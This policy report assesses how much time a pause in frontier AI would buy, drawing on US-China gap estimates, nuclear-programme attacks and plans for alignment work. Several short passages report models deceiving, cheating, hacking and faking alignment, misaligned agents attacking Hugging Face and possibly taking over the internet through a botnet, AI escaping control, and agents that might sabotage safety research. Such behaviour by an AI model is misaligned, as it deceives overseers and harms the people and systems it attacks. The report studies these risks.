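Amodei warned in September that if democracies slow down by more than their lead over China, "(unpaced) CCP-associated projects will pull ahead". This warning depends on the rival continuing at its own pace, as does the limit on one company's voluntary pause.

Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, with a range of 4 to 14, according to Epoch AI. The blogger scaling01 calls this a backward-looking gap in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, because it measures how long ago American models were as capable as China's are now. The forward-looking gap is the time China will need to reach today's frontier. The two are equal only if China progresses as fast as the United States did. The forward-looking gap is the one that matters for a halt, so tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask in *"How many months are Chinese models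 behind" is the wrong question* what the gap would be if the United States slowed down.

In an analysis published on 3 December 2026, the newsletter ChinaTalk starts from an estimate by the Institute for Progress that leading American companies have about 16 times as much AI computing power as Chinese ones. On past trends, that should put the American companies about 13 months ahead. The actual gap is smaller, and the Institute attributes about 6.5 months of the difference to distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Chinese developers also save money by adopting methods that American companies have already proven, and by buying training data and reinforcement learning environments once they get cheaper. ChinaTalk concludes that China is 6 to 7 months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American work.

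The current gap may be somewhat larger, because Epoch AI counts from public release and American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them. ChinaTalk's analyst would add about two months to the gap to account for this.

The same numbers can be used to estimate how much of their lead American companies would lose in a partial slowdown. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling of computing power corresponds to 13 ÷ 4, or about 3.3 months of lead. If the companies gave up half of the computing power they use for development, they would eventually lose about three months of their lead. ChinaTalk expects limits of this kind to use up much of the lead, but probably not all of it.

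A complete halt would cost more. Suppose the United States is *L* months ahead when it stops, and China then progresses at a fraction *v* of its usual speed because it has no new American models to follow. China catches up after *L* ÷ *v* months. The AI Futures Project puts the lead at 4 to 8 months and expects China to need about a year to catch up, which implies that China would go at roughly half speed. With a lead of seven months, measured at the usual pace of progress, the results are:

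| Length of US halt | If China keeps its usual speed | If China slows to half speed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | US 4 months ahead | US 5.5 months ahead |
| 6 months | US 1 month ahead | US 4 months ahead |
| 12 months | China 5 months ahead | US 1 month ahead |
| 18 months | China 11 months ahead | China 2 months ahead |

A slower China would also make the American halt more useful. If the United States had *w* months of work left before a dangerous capability, the most it could delay that capability by halting alone is

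(*L* + *w*) ÷ *v* − *w*.

With *L* at 7 and *w* at 4, that comes to 7 months if China keeps its usual speed and 18 months if it slows to half that speed.

ChinaTalk also considers a rule that makes companies wait longer before releasing each new model. If they waited an extra six months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of fresh models to learn from, so the gap might not shrink. But the companies would keep developing more capable models internally, so the rule wouldn't delay a dangerous capability.

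### How much does China depend on American models?

The evidence on distillation is weak. Epoch AI examined smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers and found a severalfold saving in pretraining compute on a science test and a far larger one on a mathematics test. It guesses that the saving across a broader range of tasks is severalfold. The Institute for Progress used R1 experiments to calibrate its own estimate, so the two estimates aren't independent. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* takes a more sceptical view, noting that most distillation is routine work such as cleaning up existing data. By contrast, Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft thinks the gap could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

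China might not slow down at once. A halt in training wouldn't take existing American models offline, so Chinese developers could continue to learn from them. They would run short of better models to copy only as they approached the American frontier. In the first few months, China's progress might therefore be closer to its normal speed than to half that speed.

American companies are already trying to cut off China's access to their models. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards have reduced by 90–99% the data that distillers collect to train their own models, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. But Chinese resellers offer access to Claude through foreign intermediaries. ChinaTalk notes that hiding a model's reasoning doesn't hide the code it writes or the actions it takes, which may be the most useful things to copy for automating AI research.

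Some Chinese companies want to be independent anyway. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, has banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he thinks distillation can keep closing the gap with those companies but makes it difficult to overtake them. He accepts that ByteDance will fall behind for now.

If China copied less, it would be further behind when an American halt began, but the halt would slow it less. At full speed, China would close a gap of 13 or 14 months in 13 or 14 months, about as long as it would take to close a seven-month gap at half speed. Intermediate cases could take less time. At 90% of its usual speed, China would close a nine-month gap in ten months.

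### The case that China would simply pass the United States

The strongest reason to expect China to pull ahead is that it might get more chips. Anthropic has described a scenario for 2028 in which China competes close to the frontier because American policymakers didn't build on their lead or loosened chip controls. An earlier ChinaTalk article, *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, argues that export controls hold back a whole industry more than they hold back any single training run. If the United States stopped, one well-supplied Chinese project would be enough to take the lead.

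The shortage of chips makes this unlikely in the near future. The United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours, and Huawei could use Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of its AI chips this year. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) found that Chinese hardware was improving on a range of measures but still faced major bottlenecks. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought the gap in capability was unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, but was less sure about later years. These judgements all assume that American companies keep working, so they show only that China is unlikely to speed up enough to make a short halt disastrous.

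Some experts compare China to a water-skier behind an American speedboat, who can sometimes go faster than the boat but never overtakes it. The comparison works for a slowdown but not for a complete stop, because a Chinese developer would still have its own chips, staff and models. If AI also began to speed up that developer's research considerably during an American halt, *v* could rise above 1 and the remaining lead could disappear within weeks.

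The United States would therefore probably still be slightly ahead after a six-month halt, but not after a halt of several years. The AI Futures Project thinks a unilateral slowdown can gain a year or so at most, while an international agreement could gain years or even decades. It would want the United States to speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. That requires good information about Chinese progress, which is hard to get for the reasons Arnold gives. China might also choose to slow down for its own safety, which would let an American halt last longer.

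Qian doubts that a larger lead would settle the argument. On a recent trip to Washington, several people told her the United States should get further ahead first so it could slow down comfortably. When she asked how far ahead was enough, nobody had a clear answer. Without an agreed figure, people can cite China as a reason to reject a slowdown however large the lead becomes.

### What each intervention leaves in place

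| Intervention | What remains | How easily the work could continue |
|---|---|---|
| One company's pause | Its chips, checkpoints and staff; all its rivals | Rivals never stop; the company can restart within hours |
| A temporary order against one company | The same | Rivals continue; the company resumes when the order lapses |
| A halt in one country | That country's chips and staff; foreign developers; open models | Foreign developers continue, and China could overtake the US after roughly 7 to 14 months |
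| Controls on exporting and renting chips | Chips already in the country; domestic production; methods | Training continues, but more slowly |
| Damage to one datacentre | The owner's other sites and staff; any distant copies of checkpoints | Quickly if the owner can free enough chips; the site itself may need six months or more |
| A worldwide stop to chip production | Existing chips, weights and methods | Runs of today's size can continue; much larger ones must wait for new chips |
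| A worldwide halt with monitored chips | The monitored chips; hidden chips; researchers' knowledge | Only small runs are likely to stay secret; large ones could restart soon after the agreement ended |

The AI Futures Project worries about that last possibility, because a long agreement could leave a great deal of computing power available for a sudden burst of progress. Its international plan therefore includes "mutually assured compute destruction". Even that would not remove weights people had already copied or methods they had learned.

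## What do attacks on nuclear programmes show about delay?

Governments have bombed, sabotaged and negotiated over each other's nuclear programmes for more than eighty years. No other technology has such a long record of states trying to hold back a rival. The attacks seem to have delayed the programmes by months or perhaps a few years, and a 1981 raid on Iraq may have brought an Iraqi bomb closer.

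A nuclear weapon needs either plutonium, which forms inside a reactor, or highly enriched uranium. Less than 1% of natural uranium is the type that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Machines called centrifuges can raise that share to about 90%, which is weapons-grade. Making the material is usually the hardest part of building a weapon, so attackers have concentrated on reactors and enrichment plants.

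### Osirak

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France had supplied to Iraq. Defenders of the raid say it closed Iraq's most direct route to plutonium. France also refused to help the programme afterwards, according to *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012). Amos Yadlin, who flew in the raid and later ran Israel's military intelligence, has argued that Iraq never fully resumed its programme. UN inspectors' findings after the 1991 Gulf War cast doubt on that claim. *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, in The American Conservative, reports that the inspectors were surprised by the extent of Iraq's secret programme and by how close it had come to a bomb.

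*Revisiting Osirak*, by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, draws on new Iraqi sources and concludes that the raid set off a secret weapons programme that hadn't existed before, but forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. Her shorter version for the Belfer Center, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, adds that Iraq wanted Osirak to learn how to run a better-suited reactor later, and did not plan to make plutonium for weapons there. After the raid, Saddam Hussein gave Iraq's main nuclear site ten times as many scientists and ten times as much money, according to the Modern War Institute at West Point.

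An attack can therefore add work and add effort at the same time. Let *w* be the years of work a programme has left, *q* the factor by which the attack multiplies that work, and *m* the factor by which the target speeds up in response. Then

net delay = *w*(*q*/*m* − 1).

In an invented example, a programme has ten years left when an attack triples the remaining work. If the programme then doubles its pace, it finishes five years later than it would have without the attack, but if it works five times as fast, it finishes four years earlier. For Iraq, *m* was probably well below ten, since Braut-Hegghammer describes gross inefficiencies in the programme.

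The dispute is about *w*. If Iraq had no weapons programme in 1981, a bomb might have been decades away, and the raid made things worse. Defenders of the raid assume that Saddam would have started a weapons programme anyway, which is plausible because Iraq was already at war with Iran. The Iraqi sources are good evidence of what he did after the raid, but they can't show what he would have done without it. The 1991 war interrupted the programme, so nobody knows when it would have produced a weapon.

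### Syria and the study of 16 attacks

In September 2007 Israel bombed al-Kibar, a site in Syria where it believed a reactor was nearing completion. Syria isn't known to have built another, so the raid looks like a success. But there is no good estimate of how long it delayed Syria, because the civil war that began in 2011 would have disrupted any nuclear programme.

That raid prompted Fuhrmann and Kreps to compile every known attack on a nuclear facility since 1941, along with cases in which a government seriously considered an attack but decided against it. They then examined 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007 to see whether each had delayed the target's ability to build a bomb. Peacetime attacks caused a modest delay, while wartime attacks did less, often because they missed or because the attacker didn't know where the important sites were. In 1991, for instance, the United States and its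 allies didn't know about some of Iraq's facilities.

The peacetime result calls for some caution because Fuhrmann and Kreps count only two peacetime raids, Osirak and al-Kibar. Osirak is the subject of the dispute above, and al-Kibar has no measured delay. Governments also choose targets they expect to hit, so the record probably makes attacks in general look more effective than they are. Both raids were easier because the target had concentrated its work in one place.

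The study's most useful finding is that attacks delayed programmes when they came long before a bomb was close, which is also when they have the least justification under international law. Braut-Hegghammer proposes a similar pattern. A state with little nuclear infrastructure may decide that rebuilding is too expensive, and may struggle to find another supplier. A state that can already make its own material rebuilds sooner, and its leaders have more reason to want a deterrent. For states in between, either outcome is possible. She offers this as a plausible hypothesis, and there are too few cases to test it properly.

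### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment site. A *New York Times* report, reprinted in *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (D'Ascanio, 2015), attributes the worm to the United States and Israel.

Most accounts put the number of centrifuges lost to Stuxnet at about 1,000. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, found that Iran replaced about that many in late 2009 or early 2010. That centrifuge model often broke down anyway, so they considered Stuxnet a reasonable but unproven explanation. The *New York Times* dates a loss of nearly 1,000 to the summer of 2010, when 5,000 were spinning. Iran had about 9,000 installed, according to a later report by Albright's group that *Dawn* covered. On these figures, the worm disabled about a tenth of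 the installed machines, or a fifth of those spinning.

Estimates of the delay vary much more:

- David Sanger, the *Times* reporter who broke the story, told Michigan Public (2012) that the official internal US estimate was 18 months to two years.
- Jon Lindsay of the University of Toronto, quoted by the Cato Institute, allows at best a temporary slowdown in enrichment.
- The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center (2011) disputed that the worm had slowed Iran at all.
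- Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, argues that the 2009 version may even have benefited Iran on balance.

A simple calculation supports the lower estimates. If a fifth of the working centrifuges had stood idle for a year, Iran would have lost about 2.4 months of output. The rest of an 18-month delay would have to come from something else, such as engineers losing confidence in their equipment or holding back an expansion. That may have happened, but the high estimate comes from the government that ran the operation, and its basis isn't public. Stuxnet may have slowed the growth of Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium, but the stock still grew almost tenfold between 2008 and 2013, from 839 to 8,271 kilograms.

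### The 2015 agreement

Diplomacy did stop that growth. In late 2013 Iran agreed to freeze parts of its programme while talks continued. Under the 2015 agreement with the United States and other major powers, it removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges, gave up nearly all of its enriched uranium and accepted close inspection.

Negotiators measured the result by breakout time, the time Iran would need to produce enough material for one weapon once it decided to. The Obama administration put this at two to three months before the agreement and at least a year under it. A longer breakout time gives other countries more warning and keeps the programme further from a bomb for as long as the limits last. It isn't a net delay in itself, because it is counted only from when Iran makes the decision.

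The limits lasted about three and a half years. They took effect in January 2016, President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018, and Iran began to exceed them in mid-2019. By April 2022 the White House estimated breakout time at a few weeks or less, shorter than before the agreement, partly because Iran had installed better centrifuges. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, monitored the number of centrifuges and their parts under the agreement. It lost track of them after the US withdrawal, according to The Korea Times' *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (2026).

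Critics of the agreement fairly objected that it only postponed the problem, since some of its main limits were due to expire after ten to fifteen years. But it failed much earlier, after the United States left while Iran was still within the limits. Braut-Hegghammer also cites the 1994 deal with North Korea as a sign that engagement works better than isolation. That deal collapsed too, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. Negotiated delays can last for years, but they depend on successive governments wanting to keep the agreements.

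### The strikes on Iran

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities on 13 June 2025, and the United States soon joined. In 12 days they destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Officials disagreed about how long this had delayed Iran's nuclear programme.

Price, Jalonick and colleagues (2025) reported the lowest US figure for the delay, from a leaked early assessment. The Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program* includes several of the other figures. Ynetnews' *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year* gives the intelligence agencies' estimates from before and after the strikes, which Reuters later obtained.

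| Who made the estimate | Estimate | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| US Defense Intelligence Agency, early report | A few months | Setback to the programme |
| Rafael Grossi, head of the IAEA | "Matter of months" | Time to resume enrichment |
| US intelligence agencies | Nine months to a year, up from three to six months | Time to build a weapon |
| Pentagon | One to two years | Setback to the programme |
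| Tulsi Gabbard, director of national intelligence | "Years" | Time to rebuild the three main sites |
| Israel Atomic Energy Commission | "Many years" | Setback to Iran's ability to build weapons |

Some of these estimates are compatible. Iran could need years to rebuild three large sites and still resume enrichment within months at a smaller one. Politics probably explains some of the remaining disagreement. Trump had already said that the strikes "obliterated" the programme, and his defence secretary defended that claim. Just Security noted that General Dan Caine, the top US military officer, left the damage assessment to the intelligence agencies.

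The intelligence agencies' estimate is the most useful because it gives the same measure before and after the strikes. It implies that the strikes added between three and nine months, or about six months comparing midpoints. The estimate was unchanged in May 2026, almost a year later and two months into a second war. Like breakout time, it is measured from the day Iran decides to build a weapon. Iran's lack of a bomb so far is therefore weak evidence that the strikes worked, especially as the IAEA had seen no credible sign of a coordinated weapons programme before them.

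The estimate rose so little because the uranium probably survived. Before the strikes, Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60%, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. Grossi thinks slightly more than 200 kilograms remain in tunnels at Isfahan, which would be enough for four at the same amount per weapon. Iran could enrich this material to weapons grade with fairly little effort and few centrifuges, according to The Korea Times.

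The strikes also left outsiders knowing much less about Iran's nuclear programme. Inspectors had visited Iranian facilities almost daily before June 2025, but as of November 2026 Iran had not let them back into the bombed ones, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Inspectors can't locate the uranium or a new enrichment plant that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. The IAEA had planned to inspect the plant the next day, but the bombing began that day, according to Cyprus Mail's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant* (2026).

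Nobody, including Israel, claims that Iran is enriching uranium now. But Iran argues that it needn't accept full monitoring while the United States threatens to attack, and it has raised the prospect of enriching to 90%, according to Stephen N R in *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb*. That could be a bargaining position. A US intelligence assessment from July found that continued strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026).

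Bombing removed more of Iran's enrichment capacity than the 2015 agreement did, but the agreement removed more of its enriched uranium and let inspectors check what was left. While it lasted, the agreement seems to have done more to keep Iran from a bomb, because a small hidden enrichment plant is much less useful to a country with almost no enriched uranium.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

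Enriched uranium is a physical stock, while a model's weights are a file that can be copied. Suppose Iran split enough uranium for ten weapons into five equal lots, and an attacker had a 90% chance of destroying each one. On average, enough for one weapon would survive. If an AI developer kept five copies of a checkpoint and faced the same odds, there would be a 41% chance that at least one survived, and one copy is as good as five. But an unfinished model still needs a great many chips, and better methods soon make it outdated, whereas stored uranium keeps its value.

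Most frontier AI developers are private companies, whereas governments ran the Iraqi, Syrian and Iranian programmes. An attack might scare off a company's investors, but it might also prompt the government to take over. Iraq had a research reactor and no weapons programme before the raid on Osirak, and a decade later it was close to a bomb. If an attack on a commercial datacentre led to a similar response, the country's leading AI project could end up with public money, chips seized by the government and far more secrecy.

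AI also moves much faster. Six months is a small part of a nuclear programme that takes decades, but it is about as long as the American lead over China in AI. A delay as long as the one strikes caused in Iran could therefore decide which country develops advanced AI first. It would also be harder to sustain, because better methods keep reducing the compute needed to train a dangerous model, whereas a bomb needs roughly as much uranium now as it did in 1981.

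Although a large AI datacentre is easier to find than a centrifuge hall in a tunnel, its purpose is much harder to establish. Inspectors can measure how enriched a uranium sample is, but they still have no reliable way to tell AI training from inference.

AI projects look most vulnerable to delay in their supply chains. After 1981 Iraq couldn't easily replace its French supplier, and every country that wants frontier chips now depends on a few foreign companies. In a passage that D'Ascanio reprints, Albright and his co-authors say that efforts to block Iran's illegal purchases abroad also slowed its centrifuge programme significantly, while harming few bystanders. This fits the earlier finding that losing future chip deliveries delays an AI project far longer than losing chips it already has.

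### What carries over to AI

The finding about timing probably applies to AI, which is discouraging for anyone planning to attack a leading power. The United States and China are advanced states on Braut-Hegghammer's scale. They have the engineers, the methods and large numbers of chips, so they could rebuild after an attack and would have strong reasons to. A small country with one imported cluster is closer to Syria in 2007, but is unlikely to be the first to build a dangerous model.

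An attack would probably leave outsiders knowing less about the project, as it did in Iran. This could be a bigger problem with AI, which has no equivalent of the IAEA. Much of what governments know about foreign AI comes from published research, products on sale and ordinary business contacts, and a state under attack could cut these off quickly. Outsiders would then struggle to tell whether the project had stopped, which would make a second attack more tempting and a negotiated halt harder to verify.

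Anyone who estimates the delay from an attack on AI should say what is being delayed. A company might resume training at another site within days, take six months to repair the damaged one, and reach its next major model only a few weeks late. All three figures could be correct, and officials could pick whichever suited them, as they seem to have done after the 2025 attacks on Iran's nuclear programme.

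After Iran began to exceed the limits in the 2015 agreement, its breakout time took nearly three years to fall to a few weeks. But a country that left an AI treaty could resume training on its chips almost at once if the treaty had only required it to leave them idle or use them for inference. A treaty that retired those chips, as the hardwired pause would, should give other countries much more time to respond.

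## What makes bought time usable?

Delaying a dangerous AI model, whether by treaty or air strike, lowers the risk only if there is useful work to do before the model exists and the intervention leaves people able to do it.

### What the time is for

*Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express reports that Amodei would use extra time inside AI companies to improve day-to-day operations, alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and testing. Governments would need time for verification technology, laws and agreements with other countries. Most of this work could start now, but some takes years.

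| Work | An example of how long it takes | Must it wait for more capable models? |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing known alignment faults | About a month for Anthropic's review of its RL environments | No |
| Reliable interpretability | Five to ten years, on a forecast from 2025 | Partly |
| Security | Anthropic's push began in April 2026 and was still growing in November | No |
| Evaluating a new model | 14 days under Anthropic's new rule | Yes |
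| Verification technology | One to four years for inference-only chips | No |
| Legislation | Over five years from the EU AI Act's proposal to enforcement of its rules on general-purpose models | No |
| International agreement | About two years from Iran's interim freeze to the full limits | No |

Anthropic's alignment science blog describes how alignment work on a current model might go. Researchers audit the model for warning signs, such as pretending to be aligned or tampering with its own reward. If they find any, they look for the approximate cause, rewind the later stages of training and try again. If the attempts keep failing in the same way, they change the plan or try to explain why the problem looks intractable. If each round took three weeks, an extra year would allow about 17 more rounds. But researchers can repair only the faults their audits detect, and a more capable model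 may have new ones.

Interpretability could improve those audits. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei bet that within five to ten years it would reliably diagnose problems in even very advanced AI, but he worried that AI might advance too quickly to leave that much time. Roughly three to eight years of his forecast now remain, so one or two extra years would help considerably but might well not be enough.

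Staff can use a delay before training to write better tests, but they can run those tests only once the model exists, during a delay between training and use. Security work can start right away, and the other work depends on it. If a rival steals the weights halfway through a pause, the time left shrinks to however long the rival needs to finish the model.

A lack of verification technology can hold back an international agreement. Amodei says a deal with China must have "ironclad verifiability" or be so limited that cheating wouldn't threaten a country's military survival, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. If the chips needed for verification took two years to develop and neither government would sign without them, a one-year delay would be enough only if engineers had started work a year before it began. Governments can pay for that work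 now without stopping any training runs.

Lawmaking is slow compared with AI progress. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that AI models went in four years from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. The EU needed longer than that to start enforcing its rules. Amodei therefore wants companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime, if antitrust law allows it. More time would also let the public debate how to use AI, and he considers that debate good in itself.

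### Amodei's extra year or two

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, claims that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used the time to advance alignment. In this report's terms, he is describing a net delay of that length rather than proposing a year-long halt to training.

His main evidence is that today's models are worth studying. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or do much deceiving, cheating or hacking. Studying them would have taught researchers little about alignment. Current models do all of these things, so researchers can observe the failures and test remedies. Anthropic's experiment with faulty RL environments, for example, might not have been possible with weaker models.

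Amodei also thinks there is little time left. In September he worried that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face might be able to use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the entire internet. If he is right, an extra year would double or triple the time available to prevent that.

Amodei doesn't estimate the risk with and without the extra time. He also doesn't say which problems researchers could solve in a year or two, or how anyone would know they had succeeded. In November he added that the right choices could make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this instead of arguing for it, and that his position holds only if good operations and moderate caution are enough. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, so they disagree mainly about much more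 capable ones.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years. He doesn't believe researchers are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI speeding up their work. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks a long enough slowdown would probably need China's agreement. Like Amodei, he is making a judgement, not a calculation. Both could be right, because cutting a 20% risk of catastrophe to 10% would be a great reduction but would still leave a risk that few people would accept.

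The measures Amodei has proposed so far may not gain a year. Lifland's group modelled the proposed 60- to 90-day wait before a new model can help build its successors. Even if the wait began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement, it would delay full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by a median of 3.5 to 5 months. Lifland stresses that these figures are very uncertain.

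Amodei has also suggested checkpoints, which a model would pass only if the evidence of its alignment matched its capabilities. These could delay AI for much longer, depending on how strict the standard was. Lifland prefers caps on the compute that companies use for AI research, partly because the science of risk assessment is too immature to settle disputes over whether a model is safe. A cap is easier to apply, but it would slow careful and careless companies equally.

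Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the answer. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. Karpf questions whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. This conflict of interest is a good reason to have someone outside the industry decide whether companies have used the extra year well, though it doesn't make the year any less useful.

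### Matching the plan to the time available

Ryan Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) links the work people can attempt to how much political support they have. More support gives them more time.

| Plan | Who takes part | Time gained | What people can attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, under a strong international agreement | About 10 years | Extensive safety work and a slow, controlled rise in capability |
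| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | Focused safety work |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months | Some safety work, then a rapid, "janky" handover to AI |
| D | A small team inside a company | Little or none | Whatever the team can do with limited compute |

Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, also includes a Plan E for even less support. The handover in Plan C means trusting AI systems to continue the work, including safety research, before people have had time to check them thoroughly. The word "janky" is fair because this handover could be makeshift.

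Amodei's extra year or two would fall under Plan B. If the US halted without China's agreement, China might catch up in 7 to 14 months, which is between Plans B and C. A company acting alone has Plan C at best. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, CA23 (2026) expects Anthropic's lead to be less than a month when the company most needs it.

These plans also need different preparations, which can conflict. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argues that a global pause needs public awareness, informed politicians and verification technology, while safety work led by companies needs employees who take alignment seriously. If those employees resigned in protest, they might make a pause more likely but leave the companies less careful if no pause came. Mowshowitz disagrees in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, and thinks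 people who quit while raising the alarm clearly do some good. Better security would help under either plan.

### How much could AI researchers do in a month?

A short delay would be worth more if AI could do much of the safety research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, tested this on ten failures with public benchmarks, including deception. AI agents proposed training methods and data to improve several safety scores at once while keeping most of the model's general ability.

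The agents' best methods significantly reduced the failures. They also worked on a benchmark withheld from the agents, in audits with multi-turn conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one the agents had worked on. The study gave 28 experienced human researchers up to eight hours to devise methods for the same benchmarks, and their methods did worse than the agents'. Giving the agents the humans' ideas as a starting point did not improve the results.

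The humans worked for eight hours each, or at most 224 hours in total, which is less than six working weeks for one person. They also had to produce one-shot methods, whereas the comparison used the best of what the agents found. The result is therefore good evidence that agents can beat a day's work by an expert on a well-defined problem, but it doesn't show that they would beat a research team with six months.

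Even very fast agents would speed up the whole programme only so far. If agents can do a share *p* of the work *k* times as fast as people, and the rest stays at the human pace, the programme takes

1 − *p* + *p*/*k*

of the original time. With half the work going ten times as fast, that is 55%, so a 12-month delay would allow nearly 22 months' worth of research at the old pace. If the agents were infinitely fast, it would still allow only 24. Legislation, diplomacy and building new chips belong mostly to the slow share.

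The study covered failures that researchers could already describe and measure. They may not be able to do that for some of the most worrying failures, as Anthropic learned when its audits failed to warn of the behaviour in its cyber tests. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that important parts of alignment research are too fuzzy to score and hard to supervise. Even agents that aren't trying to sabotage the work could therefore make systematic errors that neither they nor their human supervisors notice. The company would then believe it had aligned its next model when it hadn't, and more months of automated research could make people more confident without making the model safer, unless they spent much of that time checking the results.

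These agents improved models by training them, so an order to stop all training would also stop this research. An exemption for small, supervised runs would let it continue. During the 11-day pause, OpenAI needed a similar exception for the agents that tested its defences.

### How a pause loses its value

Chips and methods that accumulate during a pause can produce a sudden jump in capability when it ends. This is usually called a *compute overhang*. Suppose a ban on large training runs lasts a year, and in that time a company's chips and the efficiency of its methods each triple. When the ban ends, the company can start a run with nine times the effective compute of its last one. Without the ban, if it normally starts a new model every four months, it would have reached that level in three steps, each about doubling its effective compute.

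The run due in month 12 can then start on time, so in this example the overhang cancels the ban's delay for the most capable model. The ban has only prevented the two smaller runs before it. Their models would have given safety researchers some warning, so losing them makes the most capable model harder to prepare for.

This is close to the worst case, because companies would probably buy fewer chips if they couldn't train on them, and research on methods might slow without large runs. Governments could also limit how quickly training runs grow after a pause. If each run could be at most about twice as large as the last, a company that still started one every four months would need the same series of steps as before, and most of the year's delay would remain. The hardwired pause described earlier would retire the chips, but methods would still improve.

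Staff and chips freed by a halt can also go to other work on capabilities. In Lifland's model, Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining, with other research continuing, sets dangerous capabilities back by a median of only two to three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's decision to move more than 100 people to alignment, security and related work may therefore matter more than the delay. A hundred people do about 11 person-years of work in six weeks, and would do much more if they stay in those roles.

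Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, lists among his complaints the company's heavy internal use of compute to speed up AI research and its deals for $500 billion worth of computing power (reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Anthropic could use that compute for more safety research, but it could also use it to end up further ahead when a pause ended. Outsiders would need to see how it divides its chips between the two uses before they could say how much of a pause was usable.

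Secrecy wastes time in other ways. Companies that hide their results repeat each other's mistakes, and outside evaluators can't examine models they know nothing about. But some secrecy is necessary to stop rivals from stealing weights or methods. Evaluators embedded in a company are a reasonable compromise, because they can check its work without publishing its secrets.

### Is time gained by force worth less?

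A state whose AI project is attacked has reasons to spread it over more sites, protect it better and finish it sooner. Spreading it out makes inspection harder. Protection takes money and skilled people that could have gone to safety, and a government that expects another attack may skip tests to save a few weeks. It is also less likely to let foreign researchers near its models. This argument should be taken seriously because Iraq expanded its nuclear program after Israel bombed its reactor in 1981, and Iran refused to readmit inspectors to its bombed nuclear sites.

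Such a response could cancel the benefit of a long delay. Let *T* be the months left before the dangerous capability, *D* the net delay from an attack, and *s* the pace of safety work afterwards, where 1 is the normal pace. The attack then adds

*s*(*T* + *D*) − *T*

months' worth of safety work. If *T* and *D* are both 12 and the work drops to half its usual pace, the extra work is 0.5 × 24 − 12, which is nothing. At 70% of the usual pace, a year's delay adds less than five months of work. If the pace fell below half, less safety work would get done than if nobody had attacked.

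This counts only the attacked country's safety work. Everyone else could use all 12 months to patch software, strengthen their defences or study their own models. For dangers such as cyberattacks, this work might provide most of the benefit. It would help much less against an AI that had escaped its makers' control, because the people who train the model have the best chance to prevent that.

The main reply is that a crisis can frighten governments into negotiating. Less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project in which a series of alarming AI advances convinces the US government that it has lost control, so it seeks a joint regime with China. The project would like America to take this course but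 doesn't predict that it will.

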